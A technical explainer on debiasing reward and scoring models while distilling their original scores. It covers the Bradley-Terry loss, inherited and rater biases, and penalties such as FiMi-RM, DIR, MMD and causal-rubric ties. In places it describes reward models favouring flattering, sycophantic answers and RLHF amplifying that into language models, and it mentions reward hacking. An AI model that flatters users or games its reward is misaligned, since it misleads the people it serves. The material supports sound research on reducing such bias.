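# Removing a bias from a scoring model while distilling its original scores

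## Scoring models, their biases and the two-part training objective

A scoring model is a trained model that assigns a single number, a score, to an input. Banks use such models to rate the risk of a loan, translation researchers use them to grade machine translations, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other AI systems. Sometimes the score depends on something it shouldn't, such as the length of an answer or the looks of the person in a picture. A developer who finds such a bias can train a copy of the model both to give scores close to the original's (distillation) and to stop those scores from depending on the unwanted property (debiasing).

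In debiasing, "bias" means an unwanted dependence of the score on some measurable property of the input, called the bias attribute, A. Parraga, More and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* that the word can also mean a constant parameter inside a neural network, or the built-in preferences without which no model could generalise.

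### How reward models learn, and where their scores go

A reward model is a scoring model that learns from human preferences. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small linear layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for instance, adds such a layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the answer that people prefer. Asking people to compare answers is often easier and more reliable than asking them to grade answers.

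To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that the chance of a judge preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If x⁺ is the prompt with the preferred answer, x⁻ the prompt with the rejected one and f the scoring model, the training loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

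When both answers get the same score, the predicted chance of the human's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the slightly stronger point that the constant may vary from prompt to prompt. Training therefore determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so a score of 3.1 means little by itself.

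The simplest way to use the scores is to have a language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Developers also use the scores to train language models, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its answers, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β grows as the penalty weakens. Training can therefore turn a small bias in the scores into a strong bias in the language model. For example, suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, but one gets an extra point because it flatters the user. With β = 2, the flattering answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

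### Inherited biases

Some of a reward model's bias is already in the language model it is built on, before anyone collects preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and the others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score possible one-word replies to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. One Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom". On average across 27 prompts that asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The order flipped in another 27 prompts that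 asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the two families differ in what they value. The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models.

They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. Preference data narrowed the gap between the two families early in training, but in the run they tracked most closely, the rankings settled about a third of the way through with a gap remaining. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Even more may be needed, since an existing pair of reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, though this could be because their training method deliberately preserves features of the base model. "Freedom" is not a wrong answer, but its ranking did not come from the preference data.

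Other biases come from the people who supply the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 training examples and found that features a score should ignore appeared more often in the answers people had chosen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a reward model can learn the raters' bias and how training a language model on its scores can then amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) tested public reward models for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. It sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a misconception, then scored them with the models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for a significant share of the prompts. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found that both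 human raters and image reward models favor attractive faces.

Some of the labels that seem to show raters favoring flattery may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, with many ties, and that the widest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

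Image models show how far a tilt in the scores can carry. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, started from generated pictures of people of various races, used prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that mention no race, and let an algorithm adjust each picture to raise its score. Under HPS, a reward model that learned from human rankings of images, 89% of the pictures of non-White people ended up classified as showing a White person. The figure was 76% for ImageReward, which also learned from human ratings, and 36% for CLIP, a general image-and-text model with no preference training. HPS is itself a fine-tuned CLIP, so it is tempting to blame the human rankings for the difference. That is probably part of the story, but PickScore, which also started from CLIP and learned from human choices, showed a weaker racial ordering in its scores than HPS did. Much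 seems to depend on which preferences a developer collects and how. (The race classifier relied on CLIP too, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

### Why not train a new model?

The obvious way to remove a bias is to gather better preference data and train a new reward model, but few users can do this on the scale of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025). That project assembled 40 million preference pairs and trained on a curated 26 million. Human annotators verified a core set under a strict protocol, using search engines to check factual claims and running code to check programs. Language models guided by those judgements handled most of the data. Many users of a reward model have only the downloaded weights and no preference labels for the kind of text they want to score.

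Paying for new labels and retraining may not remove a bias either. Similar raters can have similar preferences, and starting again from the same language model brings back whatever biases pretraining left in it. Curating the data to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

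Further training on labelled data helps when labels are available. *BiasReducer* (2026), by Liu, Miao and colleagues, reports that one such method raised the average accuracy of five reward models on a bias-focused benchmark from 52.5% to 56.8%. But a developer would like to avoid this extra training when the existing model is good in most respects and has only one fault.

### Knowledge distillation, with and without compression

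The existing model can supply training targets. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large, slow network (the teacher) into a small, fast one (the student), so they trained the student to match both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels. Their networks were classifiers, which give a probability to every possible class, and the probabilities of the wrong classes turned out to be very useful for training. For a picture of a BMW, a classifier might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, which is information that the label "car" doesn't contain.

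In "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", a large network made 67 errors on a test set of handwritten digits and a smaller one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another test, the student's training images included no 3s. After a single constant for that class was corrected, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

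A scoring model gives one number for each input, with no distribution over wrong answers. Saputra, de Gusmao and colleagues (2019) met this problem in *Distilling Knowledge From a Deep Pose Regressor Network*, when they compressed a network that estimates a camera's movement. In their experiments, learning from the true values alone gave very poor results, and imitating the teacher helped, particularly when they gave less weight to the examples on which the teacher was far off. Yet they observed that the teacher's output has the same form as the true value, plus an error of unknown size, which would seem to make the true values better to learn from. *Teacher-Student Architecture for Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a survey, still lists what knowledge a regression teacher passes on as a question for future theory.

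Some of the information in a reward model's scores lies in the distances between them. Suppose three answers to a prompt get 2.0, 1.8 and −3.0. Preference labels would give only the order. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores also imply that people would prefer the first to the second about 55% of the time and the second to the third about 99% of the time. A student that copies the scores learns these margins, along with the teacher's mistakes. It can do this for any text the teacher can score, without human labels.

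In most of this literature the student is smaller than the teacher (Saputra and colleagues removed up to 93% of the parameters), but distillation does not require this. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) already used the term for any transfer from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that students with the same capacity as their teachers can match or outperform them. In debiasing, the student often begins as an exact copy of the teacher. The imitation loss moves a small student closer to its teacher throughout training, but it only begins to act on a copy once something else pushes the copy away. The penalty in RLHF that keeps a language model near its starting point works in a similar way.

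### The combined objective

Debiasing supplies the push. Write f for the original model, which stays frozen, and g for the modified one. Training then minimises

average of (g(x) − f(x))² + λ × D(g(x), A),

where D measures how strongly the new scores depend on the bias attribute and equals zero when it detects no dependence. The first part is the distillation term and the second the debiasing term. The trade-off weight λ sets the price of remaining bias in units of squared score difference. Mannering and colleagues use this form for their face scores, with mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reveals about another) as D. Few published studies apply it to the training of a full reward model, and much of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring problems such as fair regression, ranking and language understanding.

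Either term alone has a useless solution. With λ at zero, the best g is f itself, including its bias. Without the distillation term, g could give every input the same score, which would remove the dependence but make ranking impossible. Together, the two terms train g to reduce the dependence while changing the original scores as little as possible.

The old scores contain the bias, so the distillation term penalizes removing it. For example, f might give two equally good answers scores of 3.0 and 4.0 because the second is longer. A modified model that gives both 3.5 has removed the bias, as its developer wanted, but its distillation term is 0.25. The term is also 0.25 for a model that doubles the bias by scoring the answers 2.5 and 4.5, and for a model that gives 3.5 to both a correct and an incorrect answer of equal length, which f scored 4.0 and 3.0. Only the debiasing term distinguishes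 these cases. It falls when the bias is removed, rises when the bias is doubled, and stays roughly the same when the model loses the distinction between correct and incorrect answers, so that loss raises the distillation term without a compensating reduction in the debiasing term. This difference allows the objective to work, but it also makes the result depend heavily on whether D measures the right thing. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that some of the link between length and reward reflects real information in the longer answers. If D counts all of that link as bias, the objective will also reward removing the useful part.

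## Defining the bias and writing it as a penalty

The developer has to decide which dependence is wrong before writing a debiasing term that penalises it. "The score shouldn't depend on length" is too vague for this, because people use it to mean at least three different things, and a model can satisfy one of them while badly violating another.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

Independence, the strictest condition on the scores as a whole, requires that they carry no information about the attribute. If the attribute is length, for example, long and short answers must have the same distribution of scores. Conditional independence requires this only among answers of equal quality, so the score may vary with the attribute A, but only through the answer's true quality Q. Counterfactual invariance applies to individual texts and requires g(x) = g(x′) for every counterfactual pair x and x′, meaning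 two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute.

Suppose the long answers in a dataset have an average quality of 6 and the short ones 4, perhaps because careful writers include more. A perfect model, whose score equals the quality, satisfies conditional independence. It also satisfies counterfactual invariance, since padding an answer doesn't improve it. But it violates independence, because its average scores for long and short answers differ by two points. A developer could equalise the averages by subtracting a point from every long answer's score and adding one to every short answer's. Then a long and a short answer that both deserve a 5 would get 4 and 6, which is a new bias against long answers.

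Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model adds a point for padding in casual chat and takes one off in mathematics, padded and unpadded answers of equal quality may get the same average score, even though the model fails on every counterfactual pair.

Conditional independence is often what a developer wants, but it needs a measure of quality, Q, that doesn't come from the original model. Using the original scores f(x) as Q makes the condition worthless, even though they are already available, because the unmodified copy, g = f, satisfies it perfectly. Once f(x) is fixed, g(x) has only one possible value, whatever the length.

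Preference data alone cannot settle which dependence is wrong either. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain conditions one can recover the legitimate features behind people's preferences even when nobody has measured the illegitimate ones. The proof assumes that every rater cares about all the legitimate features and that no illegitimate feature sways every rater. If all the raters like flattery, their preferences cannot be used to distinguish it from quality, and someone has to decide to rule it out.

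### A hard case: the length of translations

Professional raters often grade a translation by marking its errors and adding up penalties, typically 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. At a constant error rate, a text five times as long gets five times the penalty. A metric that predicts these totals should therefore give longer texts worse scores on average, and its scores should not be made independent of length.

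*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines length bias as the average predicted score of texts of a given length minus their true quality. Two experiments test for this bias in metrics that grade a translation without seeing a human reference translation, each holding quality fixed in a different way.

The first experiment lengthened passages with correct content. The researchers took documents that professionals had translated from English into ten languages and then revised, and scored the first segment of each (one or two sentences), then the first two segments, and so on up to five. They treated the revised translations as free of errors, so a longer passage should score no worse than a shorter one. All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower scores than the one-segment passages in every language. On a 100-point scale, scores fell by 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24,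 a Google metric trained on human ratings, and by 5.4 to 13.5 points for Qwen3-8B, a general language model prompted to find errors.

One minor error lowers the score by 4 points on that scale. If a quarter of the revised segments contained a minor error, four added segments would contain one on average and should lower the score by 4 points, so the smaller drops may be partly justified. A drop of 13 points would require a minor error in more than four out of five added segments, which is hard to believe of professionally revised text.

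The second experiment kept the content fixed and varied the wording. A language model rephrased translations, and two professional raters per language pair compared a shorter and a longer version of each. The researchers kept the 1,759 pairs that both raters judged equally good. MetricX-24 preferred the shorter version 56.4% of the time in translations out of English and 51.9% of the time in those into English. Gemini-2.5-Flash, another prompted language model, preferred the shorter version only 40.6% and 42.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop in the first experiment, was close to neutral, at 49.9% and 48.9%, but it produced usable output for only 940 of the pairs, and those tended to be the shorter ones. A developer who ran only this test would have concluded that Qwen3-8B had no length bias worth fixing.

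Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty for added content to its training data, where long passages seldom had a perfect score. Using a larger version of the model didn't reliably reduce its preference for short wordings. To test their explanation, they trained a version to predict error density, the number of penalty points per unit of length, and then multiplied its predictions by length. This preserves the legitimate link between length and total penalty, since a 500-word translation with one minor error per 100 words still loses five points. A flawless translation has a density of zero and loses nothing at any length.

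Training on density reduced but didn't eliminate the penalty for added content in passages of more than three segments. This may be because even a slightly positive density, predicted by mistake for a flawless text, becomes a larger error when multiplied by a large length. Agreement with human raters about which translation systems are better rose from 86.9% to 87.8% on single sentences but fell from 85.9% to 84.7% on passages of up to 2,000 tokens (word pieces). The drop is small, but it occurs on long texts, which the change should have helped.

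### Penalties on correlation

The penalty D has to express the chosen target as a number that training can reduce. FiMi-RM, DIR, causal reward modelling and Crome, four recent methods for removing bias from reward models, all combine their penalty with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on human preference labels. The labels therefore protect performance in these methods, rather than the original model's scores. A developer could combine the same penalties with a distillation term, but the published results don't show how well that would work, because labels can also correct the original model's mistakes.

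The simplest penalty is the squared covariance between the score and the attribute:

D = Cov(g, A)², where Cov(g, A) = average of (g(x) − ḡ)(A − Ā),

with ḡ and Ā the averages over the batch. It needs only the scores and a measurement of the attribute, without any labels or matched pairs. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of g and A gives the Pearson correlation, ρ(g, A), which lies between −1 and 1. The choice matters because a model can lower its covariance just by shrinking all its scores towards their average. The distillation term resists this, and the correlation doesn't reward it in the first place. Both quantities are noisy in small batches: among 16 inputs whose scores have nothing to do with length, the correlation typically strays from zero by about 0.26.

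Covariance and correlation can also miss a dependence that isn't a straight line. Suppose three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words score 2, 5 and 2. The lengths differ from their average by −100, 0 and 100, and the scores differ from theirs by −1, 2 and −1. The products are 100, 0 and −100, so the covariance and the correlation are zero. Yet length completely determines the score, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to write 200-word answers. The same happens when the score depends on the square of the distance from the average length and the lengths are spread symmetrically around that average.

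Real reward models have curves too. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. Their method, FiMi-RM, fits the curve before penalising it. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small network h then learns to turn length alone into a number that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. The penalty is

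D = |ρ(g(x), h(A))|.

Training alternates between the reward model and the small network, eight steps each, so that the curve is updated as the scores change. In the three-answer example, a good fit would give h values of 2, 5 and 2, and the correlation would be 1 instead of 0.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 preference pairs from Anthropic and tested them on a separate set. They split the test pairs into a biased subset, where people preferred the longer answer and following the bias gives the right result, and an unbiased subset, where people preferred the shorter one. The table gives preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher.

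| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Biased subset | Unbiased subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the losses on one subset nearly cancelled the gains on the other. The standard Gemma-based model did worse than chance when people had preferred the shorter answer, and FiMi-RM fixed that. The researchers argue that accuracy fell on the biased subset because the model lost a shortcut, not because it got worse at judging answers. The table alone can't prove this, but a further test supports it. They had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and asked GPT-4 to compare it with an answer from a fixed reference model. After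 correcting for GPT-4's own preference for long answers, the win rate rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for the Qwen-based models and from 62.9% to 66.7% for the Gemma-based ones. The selected answers also got shorter, falling from 148 to 125 tokens and from 179 to 123 tokens, respectively.

ODIN, an earlier method built on a linear relation between length and score, also selected fewer very long answers in the Qwen-based comparison. But it mainly shifted selection towards medium-length answers, much as one would expect from the three-answer example.

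FiMi-RM aims to make scores independent of length. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict, since people often prefer more detailed answers and some prompts ask for them. A fitted curve also describes only the average score at each length. Suppose short answers always score 0, while long ones score +3 or −3 with equal chance, for reasons unrelated to quality. Both groups average 0, so the curve is flat, but the highest-scoring of many answers will almost always be a long one.

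### Mutual information

Mutual information catches both curves and differences in spread. It is defined as

I(g; A) = average of log [p(g, A) / (p(g) p(A))],

where p(g, A) is the probability (or density) of a score and an attribute value occurring together, and p(g) and p(A) are their separate probabilities. It is zero only when the two are independent. The difficulty is that nobody knows these probabilities, so a training method has to estimate them from examples.

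DIR, which Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose, does this with a small classifier. For each preference pair i, let Hᵢ be the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the preferred and the rejected answer, and let bᵢ record whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The classifier q learns to predict bᵢ from Hᵢ, and the penalty is

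D = average over i of log q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over i and j of log q(bⱼ | Hᵢ).

The first average matches each pair with its own label, and the second matches each pair with every label in the batch. Suppose half the labels are "longer" and the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 90%. Then the first average is −0.11, the second is −1.20 and the penalty is about 1.10. If the classifier can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero.

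This quantity is an upper bound on the mutual information if the classifier is accurate, so reducing it limits the mutual information. But the penalty can be near zero while the bias is still there if the classifier is poor. The yes-or-no label also ignores how much longer an answer is. Because the penalty acts on the internal representation instead of the final score, it may remove information the model needs, for example to check whether an answer keeps to a 50-word limit. As published, the method also needs preference labels to determine which answer in each pair comes first.

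Li and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on about 80,000 preference pairs. On a separate benchmark, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR. The reduction is modest, and it is hard to say how far the correlation should fall, since some of the longer answers may well be better. In the training data, a prompt and its preferred answer together averaged 623 tokens, compared with 707 for a prompt and its rejected answer, so the bias didn't come from a simple excess of long preferred answers.

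The researchers then used the reward models to train a language model. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2% with DIR, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. The benefit looks less general than this average suggests. About three-quarters of the gain came from one trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, and accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 66.5% to 62.0%.

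The results are clearer for biases that the researchers planted themselves, because the right answer is known. In one experiment, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training pairs, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then added the phrase to the rejected answers in a test set. The ordinary reward model scored the better answer higher in 82.6% of these pairs, and the DIR model did so in 88.6%. In another experiment, about 2% of the training pairs falsely favoured bold text or lists, which made an ordinary model score the bold version of an answer higher 89.0% of the time and the list version higher 92.5% of the time. DIR reduced these figures to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on one of its four subsets but rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points on the others.

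Penalising length and sycophancy together reduced each bias less than penalising it alone. Accuracy on the pairs with the planted phrase was 84.4% with both penalties, compared with 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone. The correlation with length was 0.445 with both penalties and 0.424 with the length penalty alone. The model trained with both penalties still did better on each measure than one trained the ordinary way.

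### Adversaries and why they are unstable

DIR's classifier gets better at detecting the bias while the reward model gets better at defeating it. Adversarial debiasing makes this contest the whole method. A second model, the adversary, predicts the attribute from the score, and the scoring model minimises

main loss − λ × (the adversary's loss),

while the adversary minimises its own loss. A strong adversary can pick up any kind of dependence, and the method needs no data beyond the scores and the attribute.

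Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, apply the idea to a model that estimates forest cover from satellite images. Like a score, the estimate is a regression output. Researchers use such estimates to study questions like how roads affect forests. If the model underestimates the forest near roads, roads will appear to cause more forest loss than they do. But there may also really be less forest near roads, and the estimates need to preserve that difference. The adversary therefore predicts whether there is a road using only the model's errors, the true forest cover minus the estimate. In tests with labelled data from Africa, the adversarially trained model's estimates recovered the true effects, whereas an ordinary model's estimates gave biased ones.

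This keeps a legitimate link, but it requires the true values. A developer who distils can't use the old scores in their place, because if f − g has to be uncorrelated with length, then Cov(g, A) = Cov(f, A), and the penalty preserves the bias it should remove.

Adversaries can also make training unstable. Suppose the adversary has learned that a high score means a long answer. The scoring model can then raise the adversary's loss by giving long answers lower scores, and raise it further by going past the neutral point and reversing the bias. The adversary then learns the reversed rule, the scoring model reverses the bias again, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version of this game, s is the score gap between long and short answers, and w is the weight the adversary puts on the score. The scoring model adjusts s to lower s × w, and the adversary adjusts w to raise it. The solution is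 s = w = 0. But if both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, they are 64% further away after 100 steps than when they started.

It helps to keep the adversary up to date, which FiMi-RM and DIR both do by alternating between training the reward model and training its helper. Sanford and colleagues also try a linear adversary, whose best weights can be computed with a formula, and a plain penalty on the covariance between the attribute and the errors, which needs no adversary. They warn that if λ is too large, the model may make its predictions erratic, since even random predictions would satisfy their constraint. The distillation term guards against this as long as λ is small enough for that term to still matter, and choosing λ is a separate problem.

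### Comparing the distributions of groups

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the score distributions of two groups directly, without training a second model. If u and u′ are scores from one group, v and v′ are scores from the other, and k measures how similar two scores are, the squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 × average k(u, v).

A common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for distant ones. With this choice, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It therefore detects the difference between the long answers that score +3 or −3 and the short ones that score 0. The three averages are about 0.50, 1.00 and 0.01, which gives an MMD² of 1.48.

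*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses MMD in a method called causal reward modelling. The method sorts answers into bins by length or another attribute, sums the MMD between all pairs of bins, and adds the total to the preference loss. This takes a lot of data when there are many bins. An experiment on discrimination used 60 demographic bins, which makes 1,770 pairs to compare.

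Their real aim is counterfactual invariance, but they consider it impractical to train for directly, because it is very hard to turn a given answer of length 100 into an otherwise identical one of length 50. In the causal diagram they assume, any counterfactually invariant model also gives scores that are independent of the attribute, so they penalise dependence instead. They point out that independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it. A model can satisfy independence and still change its score when someone pads a particular answer.

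They also test a conditional version, which compares the bins separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. In one experiment they planted "Yes, you are right." in the preferred answer of 80% of the training pairs and in the rejected answer of the other 20%. After training a language model on the scores, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

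The reason is probably how they built the data. A perfect reward model might give every preferred answer +1 and every rejected answer −1. Answers with the phrase would then average 0.6 and answers without it −0.6, only because the phrase occurs more often in preferred answers. The unconditional penalty punishes this model and so works against the preference loss. The conditional penalty doesn't, because all preferred answers have the same score, and so do all rejected answers.

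Conditioning isn't always better, though. On film reviews with a planted link between certain topics and positive labels, the conditional version reduced the bias most, but accuracy on reviews that mention music fell from 74% to 56%. The unconditional version raised it to 88%. Wang and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work. Li and colleagues object to MMD in general because it can erase score differences between groups that really differ. Their concern is fair wherever quality correlates with the attribute, and it applies to any penalty that aims for unconditional independence.

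### Ties between matched answers

The most direct way to train for counterfactual invariance is to collect pairs of answers that deserve the same score and penalise any gap between them. If Δ = g(x) − g(x′), the Bradley-Terry version of this tie loss is

D = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. For a small gap Δ, it increases by about Δ²/8, so it works much like a penalty on the squared difference. It also penalizes errors that cancel out on average, such as a bonus for padding in chat and a deduction for it in mathematics. However, it needs suitable pairs, and it gives the model no training signal about attributes that don't vary within them.

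Good pairs are hard to make. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) note that a language model asked to paraphrase an answer may accidentally change its content, and its paraphrases may not vary in the ways real answers do. Their method, Crome, mostly avoids these problems by changing the question instead of the answers. It takes two answers to one question, pairs both with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither helps answer it. To keep the reward model sensitive to real quality, Crome also adds pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one important aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy.

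With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome's Bradley-Terry reward model scored 85.5% on RewardBench, against 79.1% for ordinary training and 83.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also adds synthetic comparisons. Most of the advantage over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%). Crome did worse than RRM on the hardest chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

The researchers also tested robustness with reWordBench, which alters the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. Their most detailed results are for a variant that compares two answers directly instead of scoring each one. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy was still 19.8% lower in relative terms than on RewardBench, only slightly better than RRM's drop of 21.5%. Much of Crome's advantage therefore seems to come from being more accurate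 in general, and its scores remain far from invariant to these alterations.

Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making the ties, and all of them beat training without ties. Unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, it worked best to rewrite the rejected answer with the preferred answer's content but keep its original style. Those pairs keep the original question, which may be why they helped more there. A model probably learns less about style from a tie between two useless answers than from a tie between two useful ones.

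## Choosing what to copy from the original model

A debiasing penalty has to be combined with something that preserves the model's useful distinctions. The methods in the previous section mostly use human labels for this, whereas distillation uses the original model's scores. The scores can replace labels because a well-fitted model already summarises the labels it was trained on, and for some simple models the substitution is exact.

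### Why old scores can replace labels

*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) studies models that should not treat demographic groups differently. It proves that training a model on labels with a fairness penalty can give the same result as training it to stay close to an existing model with the same penalty.

Let y be the label of an input, f the linear model with the smallest average squared error on the labels, and g any other linear model. Since g − y = (g − f) + (f − y), squaring gives

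average (g − y)² = average (g − f)² + average (f − y)² + 2 × average (g − f)(f − y).

The last term is zero. Otherwise, moving f slightly towards g or away from it would reduce f's error, which is already as small as a linear model can make it. The middle term is f's own error, which doesn't depend on g. Adding the penalty to both sides gives

average (g − y)² + λD = average (g − f)² + λD + a constant.

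The same g therefore minimises both objectives, whatever the penalty D and the trade-off weight λ.

Suppose an input takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the labels are 0, 3 and 3. The best straight line, f, gives 0.5, 2 and 3.5, and its average squared error is 0.5. A flat line at 2 has an average squared error of 2 on the labels and an average squared distance of 1.5 from f. For the line that gives 0, 1 and 2, the error is 1.67 and the distance from f is 1.17. The difference is 0.5 for both lines, as it would be for any other line.

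The proof covers generalised linear models, which apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of the inputs. The equality fails for a more flexible g. A curve through all three labels has no label error, but its average squared distance from f is 0.5, so distillation would penalise it for correcting the original model's mistakes. The original model must also have reached its optimum, which a neural network has not if its developer stopped training early. The inputs used for distillation must also come from the same distribution as the original training data. Someone with only the downloaded weights often can't check these last two conditions.

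The result also means that the old scores are only as good as the labels used to train the original model. If the raters favoured long answers, penalised training on their labels would start from the same bias, and the penalty would have to remove just as much of it.

Reward models learn from comparisons, so squared distance isn't the exact counterpart of their training loss. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, the same theorem applies to the Bradley-Terry loss if the distance for a pair of answers is

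p log(p / p̂) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − p̂)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions, where p = σ(f(x₁) − f(x₂)) is the original model's probability that people prefer the first answer and p̂ is the modified model's. If the developer retrains the layers that produce the features, the theorem no longer applies, and only experiments support copying the old scores.

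### Adding a correction to the old scores

Ţifrea and colleagues turn the theorem into a method by leaving f alone and training a correction T, so that g(x) = f(x) + T(x). With squared distance, the objective becomes

average of T(x)² + λ × D(f(x) + T(x), A).

This method requires the original model's outputs but not its weights. A developer can try another penalty or λ by retraining only T. The correction uses the same inputs as any other model would, so nobody has to supply a person's gender or ethnicity when the system is in use.

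Most of the experiments concern classification. On several datasets, a linear correction to a three-layer network gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as retraining the whole network with the same penalty, even though the theorem assumes that the correction and the network have the same form. The correction was also much faster to train. On a task that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, 80 training runs took 11.7 minutes with the correction, including training the original model, and 85.4 minutes with full retraining.

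One regression task, predicting the amount of violent crime in US communities, is closer to a scoring model. The attribute was an ethnic group's share of the population, which varies continuously, as length does. The correction again matched full retraining, but the results varied a lot between runs, which Ţifrea and colleagues attribute to a penalty that is hard to optimise. The penalty was meant to make predictions independent of the attribute given the true crime rate, so it needed labels even though the distillation term didn't.

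The separate correction had its clearest advantage over full retraining when attribute labels were scarce. In the income task, the researchers kept the gender labels for only 0.1% of the training examples. Full retraining then did no better than a simple baseline that replaced some of the original predictions, chosen at random, with the favourable outcome. It overfitted the penalty, so the gap between men and women vanished on the training examples but kept growing on new ones. The separate correction kept both the gap and the prediction error low. This advantage matters a lot for biases toward flattery or looks, which someone has to label, but little for length, which a computer can measure in any text.

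### Distillation as a limit on change

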